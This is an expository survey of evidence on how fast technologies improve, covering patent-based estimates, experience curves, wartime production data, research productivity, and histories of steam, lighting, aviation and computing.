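Measures of performance show a similar spread. Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Functional performance improvement data and patent sets for 30 technology domains*, published records for the 28 domains plus hybrid corn and magnetic materials. They plotted the natural logarithm of performance against time and used the slope of the best-fit line as the rate. A slope of 0.651 means that performance is multiplied by e^0.651, or 1.92, each year, a gain of 92%. Papers in this field often print such a slope as "65%", which understates the yearly gain.

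| Technology and measure | Measured exponent | Gain per year | Doubling time | Exponent estimated from patents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid corn, yield per acre | 0.012 | 1.2% | 58 years | 0.048 |
| Electric motors, power per kilogram | 0.031 | 3.1% | 22 years | 0.077 |
| Combustion engines, power per kilogram | 0.057 | 5.9% | 12 years | 0.124 |
| Solar panels, watts per dollar | 0.095 | 10% | 7.3 years | 0.161 |
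| Electronic computation, calculations per second | 0.330 | 39% | 2.1 years | 1.020 |
| Processors, transistors per chip | 0.363 | 44% | 1.9 years | 0.436 |
| Optical communication, data rate times distance per dollar | 0.651 | 92% | 1.1 years | 0.375 |

Long performance records exist for only a few dozen technologies. For the rest, researchers estimate rates of improvement from patents, as in the last column. Patents form a network because each one cites earlier ones, and a patent is central if many chains of citations between other patents pass through it. Researchers compare each patent's centrality score with its score in randomly rewired versions of the network, to correct for features such as age and field that affect how many connections a patent can collect. They then average the corrected scores, which range from 0 to 1, over all the patents in a domain.

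Average centrality has a correlation of about 0.8 with the logarithm of the measured rate of improvement. Technologies connected to many others may improve faster because they can borrow more advances from them. It may also be that rapid improvement comes first and leads inventors in other fields to use the technology. In *Quantitative Determination of Technological Improvement from Patent Data*, Benson and Magee (2015) built an earlier measure from the importance and immediacy of patents, and it had a correlation of 0.76 with the rate.

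Singh and colleagues applied the method to 5.1 million US patents granted between 1976 and 2015, which they sorted into 1,757 domains. Leaving aside a correction factor, their formula is

rate = e^(6.22 × average centrality − 4.97)

An increase of 0.1 in average centrality multiplies a domain's estimated rate of improvement by nearly 1.9. The estimates range from 1.9% a year for mechanical hair removal and wrinkle treatment to 228.8% for managing computer networks. More than 60% of domains improve at less than 12.5% a year, and only 201 exceed 36.5%, the rate that Singh and colleagues give for chips under Moore's law. The 20 fastest domains all involve software, and the 20 slowest include candles, handles and hammocks.

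Singh and colleagues call these figures yearly percentages, but they are exponents multiplied by 100, because the formula comes from a regression on the measured slopes. The difference hardly matters for hair removal but is very large at the top of the range, where an exponent of 2.288 means a 9.9-fold improvement every year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. A true 228.8% yearly gain would be a 3.3-fold improvement.

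That top figure is also far above the range in which anyone has checked the method. The highest measured exponent among the 30 domains used to build the formula was 0.651. Even within that range the estimates are rough. In Triulzi and Magee's data, which use a slightly different version of centrality, the patent estimate is within a factor of two of the measured rate for 21 of the 30 domains. For electronic computation, the domain most like those at the top of the list, it is three times too high.

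A change in how companies use patents can also distort an estimate based on patents. *Food Productivity Trends from Hybrid Corn* (Barry, Triulzi and Magee, 2017) measured yield gains of 1.2% to 2.4% a year. The estimate from patents agreed with field tests only without patents filed from 2008 onwards, when the industry's patenting practice changed.

Another limitation of the formula is that it cannot produce a rate of zero or below. Even a domain with an average centrality of zero would receive an estimate of about 0.7% a year. The survey is useful evidence that most technologies improve slowly compared with computing, but it could not have shown that any had stopped improving or got worse.

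### Evidence for and against S-curves

If most technologies followed S-curves during the years on record, forecasts based on past rates would overestimate progress more at longer horizons. Farmer and Lafond found only a slight tendency to do so. Singh and colleagues add that most reported S-curves come from short records, apart from the firm-specific or temporary plateaus that Christensen and Henderson studied.

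This is good evidence against assuming that every slowdown means a technology is nearing its final ceiling. It is weaker evidence that ceilings are rare, because many of the records end too early. About three-quarters of Farmer and Lafond's 53 technologies are chemicals and metals, and much of the chemical data comes from a book published in 1972, so those series would not show a plateau in the 1980s.

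Triulzi and Magee's method could also miss plateaus, because they calculated rates only from results that broke the previous record. A technology that stalls sets no new records, so the stall adds no points to the chart. Their series for superconductors has seven points and ends in 1995, and the one for printing circuits on chips ends in 1986. Leaving out stalls could make steady exponential growth look better supported than it is in their 30 domains, where a straight line explains between 73% and 99% of the variation in the logarithm of performance.

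The records also don't show whether progress comes in waves, as Burg and Ausubel found for Intel's chips, or fluctuates randomly around a constant rate. If it came in waves, good years would tend to follow one another, and Farmer and Lafond did find that shocks persist. But they point out that many of their figures are yearly averages, and averaging alone can create the same pattern. Most of their series are too short to distinguish between the explanations.

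In information technology, the percentage rate of improvement has instead risen over time. *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, a 2011 paper by Nagy and others, re-examined six trends that earlier researchers had treated as roughly exponential. Doubling times had shrunk in all six. An exponential can therefore be a reasonable approximation over a few decades but underestimate progress over a longer period.

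Wind power shows how a technology's progress can slow while its main component keeps improving. Baumgärtner and Farmer separated the cost of the turbine from the other costs of building a wind farm, such as installation and permits. Turbine costs fell about 4% a year, but the other costs did not fall, perhaps because larger turbines are harder to install. If both trends continue, wind electricity will cost about $43 per megawatt-hour in 2050 and eventually level off at about $35. They tested their wind forecasts against recent data they had held back, and the two were statistically consistent. For solar farms, the other costs have fallen about as fast as panel costs, so the same method predicts no floor.

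### Technologies missing from the record

These technologies are not a random sample. Nagy and colleagues included whatever data they could find, but required at least ten years of cost and production figures without a gap, so a product that failed after four years could not qualify. Lafond and colleagues acknowledge that their data probably have a "strong sample bias", since their examples come from published studies of experience curves, which rarely cover abandoned products.

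Farmer and Lafond then removed 13 of their 66 technologies, including nuclear electricity, crude oil, petrol, US corn and gas pipelines, because their improvement was not statistically significant. Some of these technologies may still have improved. Brazilian ethanol, for example, became about 5% cheaper a year on average, but too erratically to pass the test. Still, about a fifth of the collection showed no clear improvement, even though it already favoured successful technologies. The share among all new technologies could well be higher, but these data are not enough to calculate it.

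Other problems with the data make progress look slower than it was. Television sets improved greatly in quality, but a series of prices per set doesn't reflect that. Farmer and Lafond also note that making electricity cleaner and safer raised the cost of nuclear and coal power, so part of the apparent stagnation comes from improvements that the data leave out.

A poor record can also reflect how people build a technology. In *The structure of technological learning*, Atouife and Jenkins (2026) note that nuclear construction costs have risen worldwide, but that evidence from South Korea suggests a country can still learn to build reactors more cheaply. They study electrolysers, which use electricity to make hydrogen from water and have little history to extrapolate. Cost forecasts depend heavily on whether experience with one type of electrolyser carries over to others, and whether manufacturers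 in China and the West learn from one another. Reasonable assumptions about this lead to widely different forecasts.

The absence of failed technologies from these records matters most when predicting whether a newly invented technology will improve for decades. It matters less for a technology that, like AI, already has users and several years of measured improvement, because most of the technologies in the records had reached that stage too. A short record still makes forecasts less certain, though. In Farmer and Lafond's basic formula, using five yearly changes instead of 20 doubles the variance of a ten-year forecast, from 15 to 30 times *K*².

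## Evidence on whether more effort brings faster improvement

Records in which production and research grow steadily can't show what happens when spending on a technology jumps. Better evidence comes from a few episodes in which production changed for reasons unrelated to cost, and from studies that measure research itself.

### Nordhaus's critique of experience curves

In 2014 the economist William Nordhaus published a simple model of what goes wrong when researchers fit an experience curve to ordinary market data. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, use it as their starting point. Cost depends on two things:

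*c* = *c*₀ × *x*^(−*b*) × e^(−*at*)

The first part is Wright's law, with *x* as cumulative production. The second is a time trend, which lowers cost at a rate *a* each year however much the industry produces, for example because suppliers in other industries improve. Sales, in turn, grow at a rate *d* for reasons of their own, and each 1% fall in price adds a further *ε*% to sales. If everything grows steadily, an analyst who plots cost against cumulative production will measure an exponent of

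(*a* + *b* × *d*) / (*d* + *a* × *ε*)

instead of *b*. Suppose that production has no effect on cost at all, so *b* is zero. Cost falls 5% a year by itself, sales would grow 10% a year at a constant price, and *ε* is 1. Production then grows 15% a year, and the measured exponent is one third. The analyst finds that cost falls about 21% with each doubling of cumulative production, almost the same as Wright's figure for aircraft. A government that relied on this curve and paid for extra production would get no reduction in cost.

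Adding a time trend to the statistical analysis usually does little to separate the effect of cumulative production from the effect of time, because cumulative production tends to grow so smoothly. In Nordhaus's own data, adding a time trend changed some estimates of *b* more than tenfold.

### American production in the Second World War

Military production during the Second World War gave a clearer test, because output changed sharply for reasons other than price. US defence spending rose almost thirtyfold between 1940 and 1942, and orders depended on events on the battlefield. In March 1942 the War Production Board dropped price from its criteria for placing contracts. A War Department review board explained the following year that "the criterion is not low costs but victory".

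Output also fell when needs changed. Ford began making its M-20 armoured car in May 1943, reached a peak of 400 a month that September and had cut production drastically by the next spring. The labour hours needed for each car still fell more or less continuously, which fits Wright's law and suggests that economies of scale were not the only cause.

Lafond and his co-authors assembled three sets of wartime data. The first has 152 monthly series of labour hours per unit, mostly for aircraft, with some for ships and Ford vehicles. The second has an early and a late unit cost for each of 523 products, from a formerly classified handbook found in the US National Archives. The third has price indices for contracts placed by branches of the War Department.

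The analysis of the monthly data modeled each month's change in the logarithm of cost as a constant plus a multiple of that month's change in the logarithm of cumulative production. The constant is the time trend, or how much cost would fall in a month when cumulative production didn't grow. The analysis of the 523 products applied the same logic to the whole interval between each product's two costs.

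| Wartime data | Average fall per month | Fall per doubling of cumulative production, apart from the time trend | Share of the total fall due to the time trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour hours per unit | 6.6% | 14% | 33% |
| Unit costs | 0.8% | 4% | 60% |
| Contract prices | 0.8% | 7% | 54% |

Lafond and colleagues conclude that production experience and the time trend contributed about equally to the fall in costs. Monthly output had a negligible effect once they accounted for both, which is further evidence against the theory that scale alone lowers costs.

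The evidence for an effect of production is strongest in the labour data. In the contract prices, the effect is not statistically significant once the analysis includes a time trend, and it disappears if each branch has its own trend, though the margin of error is wide. The results also depend on assumptions about manufacturers' prewar experience. Lafond and colleagues estimated that US factories had built about 60,000 planes before the war and 300,000 during it, so they treated the P-61 Black Widow fighter, of which the factories built 680, as if they had built another 136 earlier. Other plausible assumptions often give the time trend a larger share, up to about 70%.

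The time trend may itself reflect effort. Federal research grew very fast during the war, but Lafond and colleagues could find no monthly figures for research on each product. They cite Söderholm and Sundqvist's study of renewable energy, in which the time trend tended to pick up the effect of research spending. So the half of the improvement that didn't come from production might not have happened without that spending.

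### Pressure, machinery and lower quality

Wartime demand was unrelated to cost for the country as a whole, but this was less true of orders to individual factories, because officials gave more work to plants they expected to deliver quickly. *Learning by Necessity* (Ilzetzki, 2023) shows that this problem affects older studies of learning in aircraft plants, because plants became more productive before the extra orders arrived. Ilzetzki therefore predicted each plant's orders from the output of all other plants making the same broad type of aircraft. If the air force needed more bombers, every bomber plant got more work, however efficient it was.

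With this method, 1% more demand raised productivity by about a third of a per cent in the average plant. Ilzetzki's measure of productivity accounts for machinery as well as labour. The gains over the following year were 60% to 100% higher in plants that had already been working close to capacity. Plants under pressure were more likely to replace nearly handmade production with production lines, and they contracted out more work. In 1940 President Roosevelt set a seemingly almost impossible target of 50,000 planes for the war, and the industry built about twice that number in 1944 alone.

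This suggests that a sudden rise in demand can improve a technology by making managers look for better methods, and that practice explains only part of the improvement. The aircraft figures are therefore harder to apply elsewhere. The industry was young and still built planes largely to order, while production lines were already common in other industries. A sector that already uses the best available methods has less to gain from the same pressure.

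Much of what looks like learning can also come from buying equipment. American yards built nearly 2,500 Liberty ships, cargo vessels of a standard design, between December 1941 and December 1944. The labour needed for each ship fell so far that economists treated the yards as a classic case of learning by doing. Leonard Rapping's 1965 study attributed the fall to what workers and their organisations had learned. In 2001 Peter Thompson re-examined the case with better records of the yards' buildings and machinery. He found that earlier studies had greatly overestimated learning, because most of the gain in output per worker came from the yards' continued investment in buildings and machinery. Part of the gain also came from lower quality, as some of the hurriedly built ships later cracked.

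Thompson's result also matters for the wartime estimates. In the table above, labour hours fell about eight times faster than unit costs. Lafond and colleagues suggest that this may be partly due to new machinery and to the large number of aircraft in the labour data. A yard that buys a crane needs fewer workers for each ship but has to pay for the crane, so the fall in labour hours overstates the fall in costs.

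The plants also differed in what happened when production slowed. In *Learning by New Experiences* (1999), Kazuhiro Mishina studied Boeing's B-17 bomber plant in Seattle, which had virtually one product and one customer. Productivity stopped growing when the plant scaled down, even though its cumulative production was still rising. That fits Ilzetzki's account better than Wright's. The Ford armoured car shows the opposite pattern, and Lafond and colleagues found that Mishina's result did not hold across their data.

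### Improvement without production

*Rapid improvements with no commercial production* (Funk and Magee, 2015) examined 13 technologies whose cost and performance improved significantly without any commercial production. Wright's law can't explain these gains, because there was no commercial production to accumulate. Funk and Magee traced them to deliberate research, in which scientists created new materials, changed processes and made features smaller. Funk later wrote in *What Does Innovation Today Tell Us About the US Economy Tomorrow?* (Issues in Science and Technology) that new materials accounted for most of the rapid improvements.

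These cases show that a technology can improve quickly without production experience, but Funk and Magee chose technologies that had improved, so we can't infer from them how often this happens. Early progress in a laboratory is also not a reliable guide to what a product will cost. Ouassou and colleagues warn that costs generally don't follow an experience curve until a technology reaches the market, and may rise at first.

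Performance rose steadily even in the domains where Magee and colleagues found no exponential growth in patenting. Singh and colleagues take this to mean that long-run improvement is independent of effort, at least when effort is measured by patents. They note that patent counts correlate significantly with research spending, so they are a reasonable substitute for spending figures, which seldom exist.

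The finding is evidence against a close link between a domain's own effort and its progress, but effort could still matter in two ways. A domain can benefit from research that appears in other domains' patents. Ouassou and colleagues give the example of solar panels, which owe much of their improvement to the semiconductor industry. Slowdowns can also be too gradual to notice. With *β* at 0.2, as for chips, twenty years of constant effort would slow a 10% yearly gain only to about 7%, a change that ordinary fluctuations could easily hide.

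### The research needed to maintain a steady rate

Bloom and colleagues (2020) measured research more directly. They defined research productivity as a technology's yearly percentage growth divided by the number of researchers working on it. For chips, they estimated the number of researchers by dividing the research spending of chip companies and their equipment suppliers by the wages of skilled workers. Chip density kept growing at about the same rate while the number of researchers rose 18-fold, so research productivity fell by nearly 7% a year between the early 1970s and 2014.

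Research productivity also fell in agriculture and medicine, by about 5% a year for crop yields and at a similar rate for reductions in deaths from cancer and heart disease. At 5% a year, research productivity halves in about 14 years, so research effort has to double in that time to keep the rate of improvement constant.

Similar calculations for a whole economy face the objection that growth can stay flat even when research on any one product is as productive as ever, because researchers may be spread over a growing number of products, leaving fewer on each. Bloom and colleagues chose chips, crops and diseases to answer this objection, because there they could compare progress in one area with the research aimed at it.

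Critics can also question the use of percentages, but the choice of measure doesn't affect the forecast. After 21 doublings of chip density, the number of transistors added to a given area each year had risen about two-million-fold, while the number of researchers had risen 18-fold. Added transistors per researcher therefore rose more than 100,000-fold, so by this measure research became vastly more productive. Whether or not ideas became "harder to find", the industry maintained its percentage rate of improvement while research effort grew about 7% a year. Theories in which a constant number of researchers produces constant exponential growth don't fit that record.

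Density may also be the wrong measure of what chip research achieved. Buyers care about speed, and *Measuring Moore's Law* uses software benchmarks to show that performance gains in microprocessors slowed sharply after 2000. Measuring output by speed would make the decline in research productivity since then look steeper. But some of the spending went into qualities that density leaves out, such as lower power use, and counting those would make the decline look smaller. Lafond and colleagues cite a similar problem in a study of Indian firms by Dosi, Grazzi and Mathew, where unit costs in research-intensive sectors tended to rise with production, apparently because the research went into better products instead of cheaper ones.

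The estimate also assumes that researchers don't duplicate one another's work (*λ* of 1). If *λ* is 0.5, the 18-fold increase in researchers amounts to only about a fourfold increase in useful effort. In that case, progress has become about four times harder, and much of the extra spending went on duplicated work.

Nordhaus's problem also applies to the evidence on research effort. Chip companies could spend more on research because improving chips sold well, so spending was partly a result of progress. The research-effort equation predicts steady improvement alongside rising effort, but the same pattern would appear if improvement depended only on time and the extra spending had achieved nothing. Funk and Magee's cases make that extreme view hard to believe, since deliberate research clearly produced those gains, but they don't show how much faster progress would have been with twice the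 money.

### What a sudden rise in spending brings

Spending on production has a predictable but limited effect. With the wartime exponents, a tenfold increase in cumulative production lowers unit cost by about 12% for the broad range of munitions and labour hours by about 39% for aircraft, ships and vehicles, on top of the time trend. The effect varied widely between products, so Lafond and colleagues advise governments to check that a product's cost has fallen with experience before paying to increase its production.

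Under the research-effort equation, if the number of researchers doubles at once and then keeps growing at its old rate, the technology moves ahead of its old path. Its lead eventually approaches the time the number of researchers would otherwise have taken to double, which was about ten years for chips. This holds for any positive values of *λ* and *β*, because the surge only brings forward effort that would have arrived later.

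Duplication delays the lead. Ten years after the surge, chips would be about six years ahead of their old path if *λ* is 1, and about three years ahead if it is 0.5. The lead is much smaller in a field that is already expanding fast. If research effort was doubling every year before the surge, an extra doubling eventually puts the technology only one year ahead.

Spending can also rise faster than effort. If companies compete for a small number of specialists, part of the money goes into higher pay, which is why Bloom and colleagues divide spending by wages. If a research budget rises tenfold but salaries triple, it pays for only about three times as many researchers.

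## Histories of steam, electricity, aviation and computing

Statistics over many technologies give typical rates of improvement but seldom explain why a rate changed. Histories of individual technologies can, because engineers and historians have often worked out what sped up or slowed down their development. Steam engines, electric light, airliners and computers all have long records, but all four succeeded, so they don't show how often new technologies fail.

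### Steam engines

Coal was expensive, so users of steam engines kept track of how much work they got from it. Thomas Newcomen built the first successful engine in 1712 to pump water out of mines. It filled a cylinder with steam, then sprayed in cold water. The steam condensed and left a partial vacuum, and atmospheric pressure pushed the piston down. Most of the fuel went into reheating the cylinder after each stroke. In 1765 James Watt thought of condensing the steam in a separate vessel so the cylinder could stay hot.

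Engineers first measured an engine's "duty", the pounds of water it raised one foot per bushel of coal. Dividing 170 million by the duty gives roughly the pounds of coal burned per horsepower-hour, the work one horsepower does in an hour.

| Engines | Date | Coal per horsepower-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomen engines, average | 1769 | 30 lb |
| Newcomen engine improved by John Smeaton | 1772 | 18 lb |
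| Watt engines, average of 17 in Cornwall | 1793 | 9 lb |
| Arthur Woolf's engine at a Cornish mine | by 1824 | 3 lb |
| Ships' engines, average | 1881 | 1.8 lb |
| Ships' triple-expansion engines, average of 28 | 1891 | 1.5 lb |

Coal use fell 20-fold in 122 years, or about 2.4% a year. The table slightly overstates the efficiency of the ships' engines compared with the pumping engines, because engineers measured a ship engine's power inside the cylinder, before friction, and a pumping engine's power by the water it lifted.

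Steam engine efficiency improved very unevenly. According to William Pole's *A Treatise on the Cornish Pumping Engine* (1844), Newcomen's design was nearly as good by about 1720 as it would be until Smeaton improved it half a century later. Anyone extrapolating from those fifty years would have predicted almost no progress. Average coal use then fell about 5% a year between 1769 and 1793, mostly thanks to Watt. Pole reports that the duty of Cornish engines, a measure of their efficiency, was considerably lower in 1798 than in 1793.

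According to Nuvolari's *Data for engineering design*, the fastest sustained gains in Cornwall came between 1811 and 1846. Cornish mines had to bring in coal by sea from Wales, so their owners badly wanted to save fuel. In 1811 they began paying for a monthly report, *Lean's Engine Reporter*, which listed each engine's design and duty (the work it did per bushel of coal). Engineers did not yet have a sound theory of how steam engines worked, but they could compare dozens of engines to see which changes helped. Engineers in Lancashire, where no such report existed, mostly kept Watt's low-pressure design until the late 1840s.

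Nuvolari credits the shared data with speeding up progress. But Watt's patent had expired in 1800, which left engineers free to try high-pressure steam, and Richard Trevithick built the first high-pressure Cornish engine in 1812. The report and the new design appeared at almost the same time, so their effects are hard to separate.

The Cornish case also shows a weakness in using patents to measure effort. Cornwall's share of British steam patents fell from 9.4% before 1813 to 0.9% between 1813 and 1852, even though its engineers led the country in the later period. They had largely stopped patenting their improvements and shared them instead.

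In Cornwall, Woolf's engine had reached a duty of 56 million by 1824. In 1838 the engineer G. H. Palmer calculated from the accepted theory of heat that no steam engine could exceed 44 million, and he concluded that the Cornish figures must be wrong. His limit was too low because the theory treated heat as a fluid that passed through the engine unchanged, whereas the engine turned part of the heat into work.

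The correct theory, thermodynamics, does set a limit, but one that engineers could raise. The largest share of heat that any engine can turn into work is

(*T*₁ − *T*₀) / *T*₁

where *T*₁ is the temperature of the steam and *T*₀ that of the condenser, both measured from absolute zero. With a condenser at 40°C, steam at 100°C allows at most 16%. Steam at 160 pounds per square inch is at nearly 190°C, which raises the limit to about 32%. Higher pressure therefore made better engines possible, if boilers could withstand it.

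Letting very hot steam expand in a single cylinder wastes heat, because the metal cools during each stroke and the next charge of steam has to reheat it. A compound engine expands the steam in stages, in two or more cylinders, so the temperature of each cylinder changes less. Jonathan Hornblower patented a compound engine in 1781, but the design saves fuel only at steam pressures above about 60 to 70 pounds per square inch, far higher than he used. Cornish engines never ran above that range, and improvements to them brought diminishing returns after 1846.

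Shipbuilders took the idea further. Technics History's *The Pursuit of Efficiency and the Science of Steam* (2023) describes how John Elder, who knew the new theory through colleagues in Glasgow, put compound engines into ships in the 1850s. One of them, the *Valparaiso*, used 25% less coal than a similar ship with single-cylinder engines. In the 1860s the shipowner Alfred Holt persuaded the British authorities that higher pressures were safe at sea, so regulation had been part of the limit. By 1891, according to *A Review Of Marine Engineering During The Past Decade*, ships' coal use per horsepower-hour had fallen 16.7% in ten years and 27.9% in nineteen. Both declines average a little under 2% a year, so the improvement showed no sign of slowing.

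The cost of steam power fell much less than its coal use. *Comparative Costs of Leading British Steam Models in Relation to Water Power* puts the yearly cost per horsepower at about £24 to £25 for a Watt engine and a little under £15 for the best compound engines of the 1840s. Those figures include interest, repairs and the engineman's wages, which more efficient use of steam did little to reduce.

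### Electric light

The price of light depends on the lamp and the energy supply, which improved at different times. William Nordhaus's 1996 history of lighting measured this price in hours of work. He estimated, according to Human Progress' *Lighting Costs Near Nothing Now*, that prehistoric people worked about 58 hours, mostly gathering wood, for 1,000 lumen-hours of light, a little more than a 60-watt incandescent bulb gives in an hour. The same light took an American about five hours of work in 1800 and less than half a second by 1992.

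According to the BBC's *Why the falling cost of light matters*, 60 hours' pay would buy 10 days of continuous electric light in 1900, more than five months in 1920 and 10 years in 1990. The amount grew about 15% a year until 1920 and about 5% a year from then until 1990. Soon afterwards, compact fluorescent lamps increased the amount more than fivefold.

The early gains owed a lot to tungsten filaments, which replaced carbon ones and gave more light for the same power. After that, bulbs changed little. A filament bulb gave 2.6 lumens per watt in 1883 and 14.2 in 1990, an average gain of only 1.6% a year. Our World in Data attributes the fall in the price of light over most of the twentieth century to cheaper electricity. Compact fluorescents reached 68 lumens per watt in 1992, nearly five times as much as a filament bulb, because they make light without a white-hot filament, which gives off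 most of its energy as heat.

American power stations became far more efficient in the first half of the twentieth century, but their average efficiency has stayed at about a third since the 1960s, except for gas-fired plants of a newer design. The historian Richard Hirsh attributes the plateau partly to metals that corroded or cracked when engineers raised steam temperatures.

Measuring in hours of work also makes progress look faster, because wages rose. Visualizing Energy's *How the price of lighting decreased 12,000-fold in the United Kingdom* instead uses inflation-adjusted prices from 1300 to 2000. The same researchers, Roger Fouquet and Peter Pearson, found that the price of light fell about 3,000-fold between 1800 and 2000. Nordhaus's figures imply a fall of about 40,000-fold over nearly the same period. Much of the gap comes from rising wages.

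### Airliners

Aviation has levelled off on its best-known measure, speed. *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* (Korzekwa, 2022) compares average speeds for crossing the Atlantic. Sailing ships took roughly 300 years to double their speed and steamships about 50. Aircraft doubled theirs twice in less than 40 years, a gain of more than 3.5% a year.

That growth ended with the first successful jets. The Boeing 707, which entered service in 1958, could cruise at up to about 600 miles an hour. The Boeing 787, which entered service in 2011, cruises at about 560. Close to the speed of sound, shock waves form over the wings and drag rises steeply, so flying slightly faster burns a lot more fuel.

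Airliner speed levelled off when passengers would no longer pay to fly faster, although faster flight was still possible. Concorde carried passengers at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003, but it burned several times as much fuel per passenger as an ordinary jet, and its sonic boom kept it from flying at full speed over most land. Only two airlines flew it, with 14 aircraft between them.

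Other measures kept improving. Anastasia Kharina and Daniel Rutherford of the International Council on Clean Transportation estimated in 2015 that the fuel burn of new jets had fallen about 45% since 1968, or 1.3% a year. Safety improved much faster. In 2024 Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra put the worldwide risk of death at one per 350,000 passenger boardings in 1968–77 and one per 13.7 million in 2018–22, a fall of about 7% a year.

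Aviation's gains in fuel efficiency look smaller if the record starts before the jets. Paul Peeters and colleagues found in 2005 that the last piston-engined airliners of the 1950s had been about as fuel-efficient as the average jet flying in 2005. The first jets used much more fuel, which airlines accepted in return for speed. Jets took roughly half a century to match the efficiency of those piston-engined airliners, so a chart of fuel use alone would show a long setback while air travel was improving by most other standards.

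### The cost of computation

Computing has the longest record of very fast improvement. In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, Nordhaus (2007) collected prices and speeds for 253 devices, from mechanical calculators to modern machines, and compared them with people working by hand. He measured computing power relative to a person who adds two five-digit numbers in 7 seconds and multiplies them in 80 seconds. He rated early machines by how long they took to add, and later ones by their speed on standard sets of tasks.

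Adjusted for inflation, the cost of a calculation fell about seven-trillion-fold between 1850 and 2006, with nearly all of the fall after the Second World War. Nordhaus estimated the rate for each decade, and the table converts his logarithmic rates into ordinary yearly percentages.

| Period | Yearly fall in cost | Time for cost to halve |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.6% | over a century |
| 1945–55 | 36% | 18 months |
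| 1955–65 | 35% | 20 months |
| 1965–75 | 30% | 23 months |
| 1975–85 | 19% | 39 months |
| 1985–95 | 52% | 11 months |
| 1995–2006 | 46% | 14 months |

The figure for the years before 1945 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Comparing typical machines from different periods gives a fall of 1% to 4% a year. The best machines before the war were only 10 to 100 times as fast as a person with a pencil.

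The break in the trend most likely came in 1944, when electronic valves were starting to replace gears and relays. A mechanical calculator must move metal parts for each digit, which limits its speed. Electronic circuits removed that limit, and engineers could then keep making the same basic parts smaller and faster for decades. Rapid improvement therefore began about twenty years before Gordon Moore described his law in 1965, and continued as transistors replaced valves and microprocessors replaced separate transistors.

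In the early period, the cost of calculation fell much less than Wright's law would predict. Manufacturers had made about 1,500 calculating machines by 1890 and 910,000 by 1920, which is more than nine doublings of cumulative production. At Wright's rate of a 20% fall per doubling, cost should have fallen by nearly 90%, but the typical cost of a calculation fell only 37% between the late nineteenth century and the period from 1900 to 1939. Much of that cost was probably the wages of the clerk pressing the keys, which cheaper machines would not have reduced.

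The rate of improvement rose over the whole record, which agrees with the shrinking doubling times that Nagy and colleagues found in information technology. But Nordhaus's figures show two upward jumps, in about 1945 and 1985, with a long slowdown between them. A smooth accelerating curve drawn through the whole record would have predicted faster progress in the 1970s, when progress slowed.

Nordhaus could not explain that slowdown, and the data are not precise enough to date it firmly. The typical machine in his 1980s data had only half as much fast memory as the typical one in his 1970s data, which suggests that small personal computers were displacing large ones in the sample. Some of the slowdown may therefore be due to which machines he compared.

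The measured rate of improvement also depends on the choice of tests. Two sets of tests run on the same 30 computers in 1998 and 1999 ranked them almost identically, but one showed them improving by 27% a year and the other by 46%. Tests leave out anything that earlier machines couldn't do at all, so Nordhaus thinks his figures, if anything, understate the fall in cost.

### Sudden jumps and what came before them

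Electronic computing sped up a trend, but an invention can also occasionally advance one a long way in a single step. AI Impacts, a research group, looked for such jumps in 37 technological trends. It reported in 2020 that ten events had each clearly advanced a trend by more than a century of progress at its earlier rate. These events include the first transatlantic telegraph cable in 1858, the first nonstop flight across the Atlantic in 1919, nuclear weapons in 1945 and a new superconductor in 1987.

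Nuclear weapons are the clearest example. Korzekwa, who worked on the project, notes that the energy in a kilogram of conventional explosive had risen only 20% in the hundred years before them. The first atomic bombs released more than 3,000 times as much energy per kilogram as TNT. At 20% a century, that gain would have taken over 4,000 years.

AI Impacts asked the public for possible examples of jumps and favoured those with a clear measure of progress, so its ten events in 37 trends are far more than a random sample of technologies would contain. Some of the records were for size, and Korzekwa thinks many of the tallest structures and largest ships appeared mainly because someone had the money and desire to build them with existing methods.

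Measuring jumps in years also makes them look larger in slow trends. If a quantity doubles every 50 years, as steamship speed did, a fourfold improvement counts as a 100-year jump. At the average pace of computing between 1945 and 1980, a 100-year jump would require improvement by a factor of about 10¹⁶. No single invention could plausibly deliver that, so fast-moving fields almost never produce a large jump by this measure, however important their inventions are.

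The result also depends on which measure the researcher picks. Early atomic bombs were a huge leap over conventional bombs in energy per kilogram, but comparable to them in explosive power per dollar. A critic can argue that a researcher with enough measures to choose from can make almost any invention look sudden or gradual.

Korzekwa often found that smaller advances came before major ones, reducing or removing the apparent jump. For example, after a long period of slow progress, intense electric lamps appeared in the 1930s and explosively driven flashes in the 1940s, followed by the laser in 1960. The telegraph and the aeroplane first crossed the Atlantic during a period of about a century when steamships cut the crossing time by three quarters. He adds that progress in nearly all technology was speeding up in those centuries, which could explain the whole pattern.

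The first versions of inventions were usually poor. The first steamship to cross the Atlantic was slower than a fast sailing ship, and the first transatlantic cable failed after three weeks. Improvement then often sped up. The brightness of the most intense artificial light doubled about every 10 years before 1945, and about every six months for more than 15 years after the laser was invented. Computer hardware was an exception, with fairly smooth progress through several changes of method. Korzekwa did not test these patterns statistically, and he gives about even odds that at least one of them is mostly wrong.

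### General purpose technologies

Economists often put steam, electricity and computing in a special class. In 1995 Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg defined a general purpose technology by three features:

1. It is pervasive, which means that many industries use it.
2. It has the potential to keep improving.
3. It makes research in the industries that use it more productive, so they invent new products and methods around it.

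New uses for a technology can sustain improvement in the technology itself. Better chips make it worthwhile to write new software, and demand for the software helps pay for better chips. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg argue that chip makers and software companies will still invest too little, because neither receives all the benefits its work brings to the other.

The potential to improve is part of the definition of a general purpose technology, so it is circular to argue, as people sometimes do, that a technology will keep improving because it is general purpose. A widely used technology that stopped improving early would not qualify, so the list of general purpose technologies can't contain a counterexample. A fair test would pick technologies by how widely industries used them at an early date, including any that later stalled, and then follow how fast each improved. Researchers can also test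 the mechanism by checking whether spending on new uses speeds up improvement in the underlying technology.

### Slow adoption of the dynamo

A technology can keep improving for decades before it has much effect on the economy. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David looked to the history of electric power to explain why computers had done so little for American productivity. Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in New York in 1882. In 1899, only 3% of American homes had electric light, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories. Both shares took roughly another twenty years to reach 50%.

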